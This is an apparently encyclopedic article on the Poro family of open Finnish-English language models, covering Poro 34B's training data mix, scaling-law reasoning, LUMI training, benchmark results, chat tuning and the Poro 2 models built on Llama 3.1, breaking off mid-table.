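# Poro: the open Finnish-English language models from Silo AI and TurkuNLP

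## The shortage of Finnish text and the training mix chosen for Poro 34B

Poro, Finnish for "reindeer", is a family of open language models for Finnish and English. The first, Poro 34B, has 34 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network learns from data. Its makers began training it from scratch on Finnish, English and computer code in September 2023 and announced its completion in February 2024. The later models, Poro 2 (2025) and Poro 2 Long (2026), add Finnish to Llama 3.1, an existing model from Meta.

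Silo AI and TurkuNLP built Poro 34B together. Silo AI, a Helsinki company founded in 2017 and owned by the chipmaker AMD since 2024, took part through SiloGen, its generative AI unit. TurkuNLP, a University of Turku group that has worked on the automatic analysis and generation of text since 2001, contributed a large collection of Finnish text and training software that it had already adapted to the LUMI supercomputer. CSC, the Finnish IT centre for science, hosts LUMI at its data centre in Kajaani, Finland, as Computer Weekly reported, and gave the project its computing time.

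The fourth partner, High Performance Language Technologies (HPLT), is an EU-funded project that collects web text and trains models in many languages. It helped fund the Turku researchers, and CORDIS's *High Performance Language Technologies*, a progress report in the EU's research database, lists Poro 34B among the project's models. When the consortium started in August 2023, the University of Turku (2023) listed HPLT's data among the consortium's resources and said the goal was to cover all official European languages. Poro 34B covered two of those languages, and its list of sources includes no dataset under the HPLT name.

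A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions or hold a conversation. An epoch is one full pass over a dataset.

### Why Finnish alone was not enough

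Fewer than six million people speak Finnish as their first language. *FinGPT* (Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Finnish makes up less than 1% of the text in Wikipedia and in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many model builders use. That is a lot of text for so small a population, but developers now commonly pretrain on a trillion tokens or more. In LUMI's early 2023 interview *Research group created the largest Finnish language model ever*, the TurkuNLP professor Filip Ginter ruled out a model of more than 100 billion parameters trained on Finnish alone, joking that "Finns talk little and there are not that many of them."

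The group had recently reached this limit with FinGPT, a family of seven models trained only on Finnish, the largest with 13B (billion) parameters. Luukkonen and colleagues collected 38B tokens from web crawls, news archives, forum posts, e-books and Wikipedia (later papers round this to 40B). To train each model on 300B tokens, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3, they repeated the collection about eight times. The 13B model did consistently worse than the 8B model on FIN-bench, a set of Finnish test tasks that the group had largely translated from English, although larger models normally do better. Luukkonen and colleagues suggested that the 13B model had too many parameters and training steps for so little distinct text, and they put the useful limit for Finnish-only models of this type at roughly 10B parameters.

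The evidence for that limit is weaker than it sounds. When the Poro team tested both models again, the 8B model averaged 49.69 and the 13B model 48.92, less than a point apart. The 13B model was also slightly better at predicting unseen Finnish text. The comparison does show that adding five billion parameters produced no visible gain on the tasks.

How much does repetition cost? Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9B parameters to find out. Sampo Pyysalo of TurkuNLP is a co-author of that study as well as of the FinGPT and Poro papers. In one comparison, an 8.7B model went through 44B tokens four times, and an identical model went through 178B different tokens once. The first ended with a prediction error on unseen text only 0.5% higher. From such runs the team fitted a formula for the amount of fresh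 text that a repeated dataset is worth:

D′ = U + kU(1 − e^(−r/k))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, r the number of repetitions after the first pass, and k a constant estimated at about 15. While r is small, a repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one. As r grows, the total levels off at U + kU, about 16 times the distinct text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition did almost no harm up to four epochs and brought worthwhile gains up to about 16. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) restates the result with a third threshold, 40 epochs, where the gains end.

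By this formula, the 300B tokens that each FinGPT model processed were worth about 248B tokens of fresh text, a loss of roughly a sixth. Repetition alone does not explain why the 13B model fell behind, since the 8B model repeated the same text just as often. Muennighoff and colleagues' second finding fits better. They found that parameters beyond what the distinct text can support lose their value even faster than repeated tokens do. Their formula allows for shrinking returns from extra training, but not for harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting, or learning the training text too closely. They find that past a certain point more repetition makes a model worse. In their tests, strong weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut the penalty by about 70%. They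 set it to ten times the value used for Poro 34B.

The shortage was much more severe for a model the size of Poro 34B. Chinchilla, a standard rule for matching training text to model size, calls for about 700B tokens at 34B parameters, but the team had only 32B tokens of usable Finnish text. Four epochs of it make 128B, and by the formula above even endless repetition would be equivalent to no more than about 512B tokens of new text. These are extrapolations, because Muennighoff and colleagues fitted their constant on English web text and smaller models. Still, the gap is wide enough that the rest of the text had to come from sources other than Finnish.

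### Other languages as a help and a hindrance

Adding other languages is the obvious remedy, but it has a known drawback, which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues called the "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). In a model of fixed size, each added language leaves fewer parameters for the rest, although languages with little text can benefit from what the model learns in related ones. The team trained models of one size on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether they could tell if one sentence follows from another. Results improved up to 15 languages, especially for languages with little data. Beyond that, every language did worse, and average accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. A wider model trained on 30 languages matched the accuracy of the 7-language model, so the drawback is largely due to limited capacity.

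In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) measured the trade-off on more than 10,000 small models in 252 languages. For languages with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as increasing the language's own text by up to 33%, and it helped most when the added languages had similar syntax. For languages with plenty of text, adding other languages always hurt. The Poro team drew on this study, but its results apply only loosely to Finnish. The 1B tokens used for its best-supplied languages are a small fraction of the Finnish text that exists, so by the study's standard Finnish would be a language with plenty of text and would be hurt by adding others. But Chang and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to a lack of capacity, and Poro 34B is about 750 times larger than their largest model, which had 45 million parameters.

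Work after Poro 34B has mostly supported the bet. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8B parameters and found the curse to be mild. Supporting four times as many languages without loss of performance takes about 1.4 times the parameters and 2.7 times the total text. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Languages that share a script interfered with each other less than languages that do not, but on average they still interfered. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes an experiment closer to Poro's case, in which adding English to a fixed 90B tokens of text in other languages did not make the model worse at those languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which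 a model represents meaning has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. According to the paper, the curse observed in experiments depends on data, computing power and the choice of test.

None of these later results was available in 2023. From the literature of the time Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (2024), in *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, drew six lessons for a model in a small language:

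1. Combine a few languages, not dozens.
2. Choose languages that share a script, such as the Latin alphabet.
3. Choose languages from the same family.
4. Include translated sentence pairs, to connect the languages directly.
5. Repeat the text of the small language, but for no more than four epochs.
6. Add program code to the natural language.

Finnish cannot meet the condition about language families because it is a Uralic language, and its relatives are either even smaller, like Estonian, or distant, like Hungarian. It shares little with English beyond the alphabet. The team expected the sentence pairs to make up for some of that distance. For code, there was direct evidence from Muennighoff and colleagues, who replaced up to half of a model's English text with Python code and saw no decline on 19 language tasks.

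### What went into the trillion tokens

Silo AI's *Poro 34B Model Card*, the data sheet that accompanies the model, gives the following mix.

| Ingredient | Dataset | Epochs | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web text | SlimPajama | 1 | 541.7B | 54.16% |
| Program code | StarCoder | 1.52 | 315.4B | 31.53% |
| Finnish | TurkuNLP's collection | 4 | 131.5B | 13.05% |
| English–Finnish sentence pairs | Tatoeba | 1 | 8.0B | 0.81% |
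| Public-domain books in English | Project Gutenberg | 1 | 4.5B | 0.46% |
| Total | | | 1,001.1B | 100.01% |

The rows add up to slightly more than a trillion tokens. The Finnish figure may contain an error, since 13.05% of the total is closer to 130.5B. A chart in the conference version of *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues, 2025) shows 129B. The difference does not affect the argument.

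Finnish made up only 4.1% of the distinct text, and English more than two thirds. Four passes over the Finnish and one and a half over the code raised Finnish to 13% of the tokens the model processed and lowered English to a little over half. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, the 128B Finnish tokens processed in those four passes were as useful as about 119B tokens of new text, so very little was lost by repeating. Poro 34B was still trained on less than half as much Finnish as the FinGPT models, which had 300B tokens of it, so the amount of Finnish could not explain any advantage it had over them in the language.

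About 84% of the Finnish text comes from web crawls, 13% from discussion forums, 2% from news, and about half a percent each from out-of-copyright books and Wikipedia. Nearly all the forum text is from Suomi24, Finland's largest social networking site, whose archive holds 95 million comments from 2001 to 2020. The news comes from the public broadcaster Yle and the Finnish News Agency, STT. The team took all of this text from the FinGPT collection but left out two National Library of Finland datasets for copyright reasons, which reduced the total from 38B tokens to 32B.

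TurkuNLP had already cleaned the material for FinGPT. A filter for text unlike standard Finnish removed 15% to 20% of the web crawls, and a classifier for obscenity and abuse removed 23% of the largest one. The group also deleted duplicate passages, but only within each dataset. All three web collections draw on Common Crawl, so some pages probably occur in more than one of them, and Poro 34B may have been trained on those pages more than four times.

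Each sentence pair became two training documents, each containing a translation request and its answer. For the English sentence "The lake is frozen" and its Finnish translation, "Järvi on jäässä", the first document has a marker for the user's turn, the request "Translate into Finnish:" and the English sentence, followed by a marker for the assistant's turn and the Finnish sentence. The second document reverses the direction. Poro 34B's pretraining data therefore included requests and answers, while most models are pretrained only on running text, though all of these requests were for translations.

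Silo AI's *Europe's Open Language Model Poro* (2024), the company's announcement of the finished model, credits the model's Finnish results to the pairing with larger languages, to work on how often to reuse the Finnish text, and to the translated pairs. It calls the link between the languages crucial. The Poro paper does not support such specific claims. The choice of four epochs followed a rule of thumb from Muennighoff and colleagues. Poro also differs from FinGPT in model size, English text, code, sentence pairs and the number of passes over the Finnish text, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

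Separating these effects requires ablations, in which researchers retrain a model without one ingredient and compare the results. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) reports related controlled experiments, with Arabic as the scarce language and English as the addition. Adding English improved the models more than searching for better training settings did. However, the largest of those models had 1.43B parameters, and Arabic and English, unlike Finnish and English, do not share a script. There is no such test for Poro 34B. Luukkonen and colleagues state that they lacked the resources for ablations, and that they chose the large share of code and the format of the sentence pairs without fully knowing what effect either would have. They say only that the model's performance suggests these choices did no notable harm.

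## How Poro 34B was trained on LUMI and how it performed

### Tokenizer, architecture and computation

Luukkonen and colleagues knew of no tokenizer that suited Finnish, English and code together, so they built one with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. It uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. They trained it on equal amounts of Finnish, English and code, although English dominates the model's training mix. Its fertility, or average number of tokens per word, is 1.38 for Finnish, compared with 1.23 for FinGPT's tokenizer and 3.14 for that of Llama 33B, a mainly English model that Meta released in 2023. Low fertility reduces the compute needed to process a text and lets a model take in more text at once. Poro's tokenizer fits about 1,480 Finnish words into 2,048 tokens,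 while Llama's fits about 650.

Poro 34B was trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, which the team acknowledged was short by the standards of the time. Its architecture follows BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176B parameters. Poro 34B has 54 layers, each with 56 attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token counts towards predicting the next. It represents word order with ALiBi, a method that lowers the weight of an earlier token in proportion to its distance. The same rule applies at any distance, so users can in principle extend the model to longer texts.

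The training ran on 128 of LUMI's 2,978 GPU nodes, each with four AMD MI250X GPUs. Each GPU contains two processors, so the 512 GPUs acted as 1,024 devices. One copy of the model took up eight devices, and 128 copies processed different text in parallel, pooling their results after every 4.2 million tokens. Most training software of the time ran only on Nvidia chips, so the team reused a version of Megatron-DeepSpeed that TurkuNLP had converted to run on AMD chips for FinGPT.

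The system processed 174,378 tokens per second, so a trillion tokens took about 66 days of running time. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 34.2B × 1T, or about 2 × 10²³ operations. The hardware performed about 2.8 × 10²³, mainly because the software discarded intermediate results to save memory and recomputed them when needed.

The team estimated that training used 448 MWh of energy, assuming that the GPUs always ran at full power. This figure excludes the rest of each node, whose consumption nobody logged. Because LUMI runs on hydroelectric power, the team counted the emissions as zero, but acknowledged that this is debatable and cited an estimate of 0.024 kg of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour for hydropower. At that rate, training emitted about 11 tonnes of CO₂.

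### Benchmark results in Finnish, English and code

Luukkonen and colleagues compared the finished base model with FinGPT and with four open models from 2023. They chose general-purpose English models of similar size and training length, rather than the strongest available, so that differences in scores would reflect the multilingual training. The scores therefore show how Poro 34B compares with open models of 2023 and early 2024, but not with later ones.

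| Average score (%) | Poro 34B | Llama 33B | MPT 30B | Falcon 40B | FinGPT 8B | FinGPT 13B | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish (FIN-bench, 11 tasks) | 66.3 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 42.6 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 45.6 |
| English (6 tests) | 50.6 | 60.0 | 52.6 | 49.9 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 35.4 |
| Code (2 tests) | 41.8 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 38.6 | – | – | 49.1 |

For FIN-bench, the team put three solved examples before each question. Every task counts equally in the average, even though the one on ambiguous sentences has 60 questions and arithmetic has 1,923. Poro 34B led by almost 13 points. Its largest gains over FinGPT 8B were in analogies (77.7 against 40.0) and in recognising what a user wants (83.2 against 51.4). It was slightly behind FinGPT 13B on cause and effect, and it scored 53.7 on common misconceptions, close to the 50 expected from guessing between two options.

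In English, Poro 34B was level with MPT and Falcon, which had trained on a trillion tokens of mostly English text, and more than nine points behind Llama, which had trained on 1.4 trillion. On code it came second to StarCoder, a model specialized for code. The published code average of 41.8 is probably an error, since the two code scores in the paper average 42.3. Silo AI's *Poro 34B chat is here*, the 2024 launch post for the chat version, describes the base model as "on par" with Llama 33B and better than Falcon and MPT. In English that is wrong for Llama and MPT, and it holds only if Finnish and code are counted too. The claim in Silo AI's earlier announcement that the Finnish results came without compromising English is easier to defend, given the scores of MPT and Falcon, though the team trained no English-only model for comparison.

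Poro 34B's larger size may help explain why it beat FinGPT, since larger models tend to learn more from each token. Luukkonen and colleagues tested a checkpoint after every 100B tokens, and the first already beat the best FinGPT model on FIN-bench. By then Poro 34B had seen only about 13B tokens of Finnish and used about 2.1 × 10²² operations (6 × 34.2B × 100B), slightly fewer than the 2.4 × 10²² used by FinGPT 13B (6 × 13.3B × 300B). Extra computation therefore doesn't explain its lead over FinGPT 13B, but it might help explain its lead over the smaller and better FinGPT model, which used only about 1.4 × 10²² operations. Llama 33B and MPT 30B also beat FinGPT on this test, so doing so takes little Finnish.

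Poro 34B was barely better than FinGPT 13B at predicting unseen Finnish text, yet it scored 17 points higher on FIN-bench. Its perplexity per character, roughly the number of equally likely options for each character, was 1.89, compared with 1.92 for FinGPT and 2.98 for Llama 33B. Poro's lead over FinGPT on FIN-bench probably came less from a better command of Finnish than from general knowledge and skill at picking up a task from examples, both of which English text and code can teach.

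Poro 34B also beat FinGPT 8B in outside tests. *Ahma-3B for Finnish*, Finnish-NLP's model card for a smaller Finnish model, includes a rerun of FIN-bench with a compressed, 8-bit version of Poro 34B. On the same 11 tasks, with three examples, Poro averages 66.0 and FinGPT 8B averages 50.3, almost exactly the team's own result. Without examples, the averages fall to 51.5 and 43.0, nearly halving Poro's lead. More than half of the remaining lead comes from a single task, recognising what a user wants.

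Researchers at Aalto University and the University of Helsinki tested grammar directly in *LLMs' morphological analyses of complex FST-generated Finnish words* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2024). They used a rule-based program to produce 2,000 noun forms so rare that the models had probably never trained on them, then asked each model for the number, grammatical case and possessor. Poro 34B almost never got all three right, and neither did Llama 2 70B, which is twice its size. GPT-4 Turbo did much better, but not as well as small networks trained on 80,000 such forms, which reached 84% accuracy.

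Poro's tokenizer may be part of the cause. It splits "lyhtyjämme" ("our lanterns") into "ly", "hty" and "jämme", which puts the ending for "our" in the same token as the case ending. Llama's tokenizer leaves "me" as a separate token at the end of the word. With long tokens, a model has to relearn the same possessive ending in each combination. If this is right, the low fertility that makes Finnish efficient to process also makes its grammar harder to analyse. Moisio and colleagues offer this only as a possible cause, and note that a model may use a word form correctly without being able to name its case. Poro 34B also often gave answers outside the possible categories, which is not surprising for a base model.

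### Writing in Finnish, and the weakness of translated tests

English models did so well on FIN-bench that the team doubted its own benchmark. Llama 33B had outscored FinGPT without being able to write usable Finnish, so Poro's score might not prove that it could write Finnish either. For the 2024 preprint, Luukkonen and colleagues had each model write five texts for each of 50 recent Yle news headlines and 50 thesis titles. GPT-4 compared the other models' texts with Poro's on vocabulary, grammar and coherence. It judged each pair twice, with the order switched, and the team recorded a tie if the verdict changed. The preprint lists the other models' wins and ties, and Poro won the remaining comparisons.

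| Rival | News: rival wins | News: Poro wins | Theses: rival wins | Theses: Poro wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT 8B | 52.0% | 35.6% | 46.0% | 44.0% |
| FinGPT 13B | 53.2% | 33.6% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| Llama 33B | 2.0% | 89.6% | 0.8% | 88.8% |
| MPT 30B | 10.8% | 77.6% | 21.2% | 71.6% |
| Falcon 40B | 0.8% | 92.8% | 0.4% | 89.6% |

The preprint describes Poro 34B as "roughly on par" with FinGPT and only narrowly behind on news. That is fair for thesis titles, at least against FinGPT 8B, but it understates FinGPT's lead on news, where FinGPT 13B won 133 of the 217 comparisons that had a winner (61%). On this evidence, FinGPT 13B, which was trained only on Finnish, generated better Finnish news text than Poro, even though Poro scored far higher on FIN-bench.

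The peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, replaces this experiment with another. Luukkonen and colleagues translated MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation questions, into Finnish, had native speakers correct the translation, and left out mathematics and coding. Since these were base models, each prompt began with a few sample answers in Finnish. GPT-4 Turbo and two native speakers chose between Poro's answers and those of other models. The two speakers were co-authors, but they did not know which model had written which answer. They agreed with each other 88.8% of the time and with GPT-4 Turbo about 90% of the time. This agreement is better support for GPT-4 Turbo's judgments than the preprint offered.

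This time Poro 34B beat FinGPT as well, largely because the FinGPT models handled the task poorly, often ignoring the question or giving very short answers. The new test is closer to what users want from a model, but it does not overturn the earlier finding about fluent prose. The team did not consider Poro's answers good enough for users either, because the model often invented facts and missed instructions.

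The English model Llama 33B scored 3.7 points higher than FinGPT 8B on FIN-bench, yet it won 2% or less of its writing comparisons with Poro, while FinGPT won about half. These results are consistent because a multiple-choice test only requires a model to rank answers that somebody else has written. The model must understand enough Finnish to tell the answers apart, but it doesn't have to write any. Questions translated from English also tend to reward knowledge that is common in English text, and some need hardly any language. MPT 30B, another English model, had the best arithmetic score on FIN-bench, for example. Luukkonen and colleagues found that when the English models had to write, the text looked like Finnish on the surface but was mostly nonsense.

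TurkuNLP has since rebuilt the benchmark. In *FIN-bench-v2*, Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) trained four small models on different collections of Finnish text and tracked their scores on each task during training. They kept tasks on which scores rose steadily, clearly exceeded random variation and chance, and ranked the models consistently. Six of the 11 tasks in Poro's average failed these criteria: arithmetic, cause and effect, empirical judgments, intent recognition, misconceptions and sentence ambiguity.

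On the other five tasks, the published scores average 68.1 for Poro 34B, 52.1 for Llama 33B and 51.0 for FinGPT 8B. Poro's lead over FinGPT grows slightly, while Llama's lead over FinGPT nearly disappears. The selection is an imperfect guide, because the test models had only 2.15B parameters and a task that is too hard for them may still be informative for a 34B model.

Kytöniemi and colleagues also found that a model trained only on Finnish machine-translated from English consistently beat those trained on Finnish written by people. They suspect it had learned the style of translated text, which most of the test questions share. A translated benchmark can thus favour translated-sounding Finnish over natural Finnish, in addition to favouring knowledge of English. This effect is probably small for Poro 34B, since sentence pairs made up less than 1% of its training tokens.

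### Translation

Poro 34B's training had prepared it most directly for translation, and its translation results were among its best. Luukkonen and colleagues tested it on the first 100 sentences of Flores-101, a standard translation test, giving it eight examples each time. They scored the output in spBLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how much a translation overlaps with a human one.

From English into Finnish, Poro 34B scored 37.6, Google Translate 37.3 and OPUS-MT, an open translation system, 37.2. From Finnish into English, GPT-4 scored highest, at 40.2, followed by Poro at 39.8 and Google Translate at 39.0. The team concluded that Poro outperformed Google Translate and was about level with GPT-4.

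A lead of 0.3 points on 100 short sentences is too small to establish the first claim. Most of the rivals' scores came from a 2023 study by other researchers, and when the Poro team reran some of the tests, the results differed by more than 0.3 points. GPT-4 rose from 35.3 to 37.5 in translation into Finnish, practically the same as Poro's score, while two open systems fell by about two and three points. The paper's table keeps the older figures for consistency, so a reader who misses the footnote will think that Poro clearly beat GPT-4 in translation into Finnish.

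The second test is larger, with more than 11,000 sentences from Tatoeba. Poro 34B scored 47.3 into Finnish and 60.5 into English, against 46.7 and 58.4 for OPUS-MT, the best of three open translation systems. The team left out the commercial systems because of the cost. Poro had trained on sentence pairs from the same collection, which suited it to this test, and the sentences are again short and simple. The results still support the view that a general-purpose model could match dedicated translation systems between these two languages. The team soon used Poro's translation ability to make training data for a chat model.

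### The chat version

Almost all public examples of instructions and good answers are in English, and a model trained only on English examples tends to answer Finnish questions in English. For Poro 34B Chat, Silo AI had the base model translate English examples into Finnish and then trained it on both sets. The chat model averaged 5.73 out of 10 on the Finnish MT-Bench, according to figures that Finnish-NLP copied from the chat model's card. Scores varied widely by category, from 9.6 for the humanities and 7.6 for writing to 3.65 for reasoning, 3.05 for coding and 1.25 for mathematics. These scores fit the recommendation in Silo AI's launch post to use the model for customer support and assistants, but not its recommendation for "co-pilots" and writing code.

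*Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) describes in detail how a second chat model was built on Poro 34B. Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo started with 4,692 English conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection of volunteers' dialogues. They used Poro to translate these into Finnish and kept 4,399 translations after cleaning. In supervised fine-tuning, the base model learned to produce the assistant's side of the conversations. Direct preference optimisation then trained it on pairs of answers to the same question, raising the probability of the answer rated more helpful relative to that of the other. This step used 7,221 English pairs and 6,037 translated ones.

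They tested the result with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or answering in a set format. They machine-translated the questions into Finnish and dropped 31 that required other languages, leaving 510.

| Training data | English instructions followed | Finnish instructions followed | Replies in Finnish to Finnish prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English conversations only | 36.4% | 31.4% | 47.5% |
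| Plus 10% of the Finnish ones | 40.0% | 32.7% | 90.0% |
| Plus all the Finnish ones | 40.0% | 34.5% | 95.7% |
| Plus preference pairs in both languages | 44.7% | 37.8% | 95.5% |

A few hundred translated conversations were enough to make the model answer in Finnish. Zosa and colleagues add that it then followed Finnish instructions nearly as well as a model trained on the full set. This second claim is less certain, because the score dropped to 28.6% with 20% of the Finnish data, below the English-only model, so gaps of two or three points may be chance. Training on English preference pairs alone raised the Finnish score to 36.7%, slightly more than Finnish pairs alone did.

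Even the best version followed fewer than four in ten Finnish instructions. After fine-tuning on all the conversations, the model did worst when it had to combine several steps, and it tended to mix English into its Finnish when asked for a data format such as JSON. Zosa and colleagues attribute the mixing to their translated data, in which they had left code blocks, including English comments, untranslated. In its launch post, Silo AI acknowledged that translated examples often keep the nuances of the original language, and invited Finnish speakers to write new ones for Avoin Avustaja, TurkuNLP's Finnish counterpart to OpenAssistant.

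## Poro 2: adding Finnish to Meta's Llama models

The team built its next models by adding Finnish to Llama 3.1 rather than training from scratch. AMD released them in 2025 as Poro 2, with 8B and 70B parameters. The name originally referred to a planned model for English and five Nordic languages, described in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Europe’s Open Language Model Family Poro Extends Checkpoints, Languages and Modalities*, a reprint of the project's 2023 press release.

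Continued pretraining resumes next-token training of a finished base model on new text. In *Continued Pretraining*, Zosa, Luoma and colleagues (2025) tried this on several existing models and found that skill in English was the best predictor of how well a model would learn Finnish. Llama 3.1 8B adapted better than multilingual models that were weaker in English. English scores may partly reflect other factors, such as the amount and quality of a model's training text, but they still helped the team choose a starting point. Llama 3.1 also came in a small and a large version, so the team could first test its methods on the 8B model with less compute.

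Adding Finnish to the Llama models took much less computation than training Poro 34B. At six operations per parameter per token, training on 165B tokens takes 6 × 8.03B × 165B, or about 8 × 10²¹ operations, for the 8B model. The 70B model, which has 70.55B parameters according to AMD Silo AI's *Poro 2 70B Instruct Model Card*, takes about 7 × 10²². These are 4% and 34% of the 2 × 10²³ operations that Poro 34B needed. The figures exclude the far larger amount of computation that Meta had already spent on Llama 3.1, so the method saves computation only when someone else has already trained the base model.

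The team also kept Llama's tokenizer, which is less efficient for Finnish than the one built for Poro 34B, so less Finnish text fits into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

### Adding Finnish without losing English

A model trained on new material tends to lose skills that the material doesn't exercise, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix in some of the original training text, up to half of the total if the new material is very different. TurkuNLP did this in 2023, when Luukkonen and colleagues included BLOOM's original data in the mix they used to add Finnish to that model. Meta has not disclosed Llama's training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Poro* entry, so the Poro 2 team needed substitutes: FineWeb-Edu for English educational web pages, StarCoder for code and FineMath for mathematics.

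The first training mix was 70% Finnish, 25% English, 4% code and 1% sentence pairs. After 50B tokens, the 8B model's average score had risen by about 6 points in Finnish and fallen by about 10 in English, with the largest losses in mathematics, which the mix lacked. The 70B model's mathematics scores fell much less on the same mix. When the team replaced the code with mathematics, the 8B model largely kept its English mathematics scores and improved its Finnish ones, although the mathematics texts were mainly in English.

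The final mix was 30% Finnish, 30% English, 30% code and 10% mathematics. Finnish made up a smaller share than in the first trial, but the amount rose from 35B to 50B tokens because the total grew to 165B. The other material grew from 15B tokens to about 115B. The team thus preserved the model's existing skills mainly by using more computation rather than less Finnish.

To choose the Finnish text, Zosa and colleagues trained the 8B model for one full pass over each of three public web collections. FineWeb2, with 50B Finnish tokens, gave the best Finnish scores. HPLT v2, made by the EU project that partnered on Poro, was the largest collection, at 61B tokens, but gave the weakest scores.

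Repeating the Finnish text brought no reliable gain. The team tried one, two and three passes over 44B tokens in the proportions of the first mix, and English scores fell steadily as training went on. Poro 34B had gone through its Finnish text four times, following Muennighoff and colleagues. Both results can be right because the training conditions differed. Poro 34B was trained from scratch and needed about a trillion tokens, and a single pass over the Finnish text would have supplied less than 4% of them. Llama 3.1 already had general knowledge and some Finnish, and longer training gave it more opportunity to forget. Muennighoff and colleagues also measured how well models predict unseen text, while the Poro 2 team relied on benchmark scores, which can miss small gains in fluency.

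English-Finnish sentence pairs, which Silo AI had credited with part of Poro 34B's success, brought no overall gain. Adding more of them improved translation slightly, but the team left them out of the final mix for simplicity. Translation into Finnish still improved greatly, so a model that starts from Llama can do without them. They may still have helped Poro 34B, which was trained from scratch.

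### Gains and losses in the base models

Zosa and colleagues tested the finished base models on five English benchmarks and their Finnish translations, and on code and translation.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Poro 2 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Poro 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish average | 39.2 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 64.2 |
| English average | 67.0 | 61.5 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| English average without mathematics | 64.3 | 63.2 | 71.4 | 71.9 |
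| Mathematics in English (GSM8K) | 78.0 | 54.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| Mathematics in Finnish (GSM8K) | 30.9 | 44.4 | 69.9 | 72.8 |
| Code (HumanEval, first attempt) | 36.0 | 31.1 | 57.3 | 48.8 |
| English to Finnish (BLEU) | 23.9 | 36.5 | 35.0 | 40.0 |

The 8B model gained almost 11 points in Finnish, while the 70B model, which started much higher, gained about 4. Size still mattered more than language training, since the original Llama 3.1 70B beats Poro 2 8B in Finnish by 10 points.

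The Finnish tests are machine translations, which raises the same doubts as FIN-bench did. Bijl de Vroe, Stampoulidis and colleagues at AMD (2025) compared a machine translation of one of these tests, ARC-Challenge, with a new human translation. Scores were fairly close and larger models stayed ahead of smaller ones, but the ranking of base models against their chat versions changed. Machine-translated tests therefore seem adequate for comparing one base model with another, which is the comparison made here. Kytöniemi and colleagues dropped the Finnish versions of two of the other tests, GSM8K and MMLU, from their benchmark, but again based on results from much smaller models.

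Coding performance fell at both model sizes, even though code made up 30% of the training mix. Zosa and colleagues suspect that Meta's code data differed from the StarCoder data in quality or composition. If so, a large amount of substitute data does not fully make up for not having the original.

The even larger reported fall in English mathematics, from 78.0 to 54.8, may not be real. *Enabling Language-specific Reasoning in Multilingual Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Hakala, Luoma and colleagues, 2026) reports English GSM8K scores of 50.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 54.6 for Poro 2 8B. On those figures, Poro 2 improved on Llama. Poro's score and Llama's Finnish score barely differ between the two AMD tables, so the error or change of method probably affects only Llama's English result.

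The lower figure is more plausible. At 78.0, the small Llama would be three points behind the 70B model in English mathematics but 39 points behind it in Finnish. It would also be odd for a trial with 4% mathematics data to preserve mathematical skill and for the final run with 10% to lose 23 points. A mix-up with the instruct version of Llama could explain the high score, but AMD has not commented on the discrepancy. With the newer figures, Poro 2 8B averages 60.4 in English, compared with 59.0 for Llama, and the only clear loss from adding Finnish is in code.

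### Instruction tuning with answers from a larger Llama

After tuning Poro 34B on translated conversations, Zosa and colleagues named synthetic data (examples written by a model) as a next step. The team created such data for Poro 2. They used Poro 34B to translate English prompts from Tulu 3, a public instruction collection, into Finnish, then used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to write answers in Finnish. This avoided training Poro 2 on translated answers, whose faults it might have copied.

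The full set has about 1.4 million examples. Some 700,000 are English prompts and 650,000 are Finnish ones, nearly all with answers from Llama 3.3. The rest includes 14,000 longer, model-generated English conversations, about 5,000 conversations from OpenAssistant, 1,000 translations from the European Parliament and only 100 examples from TurkuNLP's Avoin Avustaja.

Llama 3.3 generated up to 64 answers to each prompt, and an automatic judge picked one. For English, the team used ArmoRM, a model built to rate answers. On Finnish, ArmoRM worked no better than choosing at random, so the team had a language model rate each answer for quality and fluency instead. People who checked a sample couldn't reliably tell answers with high fluency scores from those with low ones. The team had no dependable way to filter out clumsy Finnish, so some of it has probably passed from Llama 3.3 into Poro 2.

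The team then did preference tuning with the HelpSteer3 dataset. The English part alone worked as well as English and Finnish together, so they used only English. This fits the earlier results of preference tuning on Poro 34B.

| Instruct models | Llama 3.1 8B | Poro 2 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Poro 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
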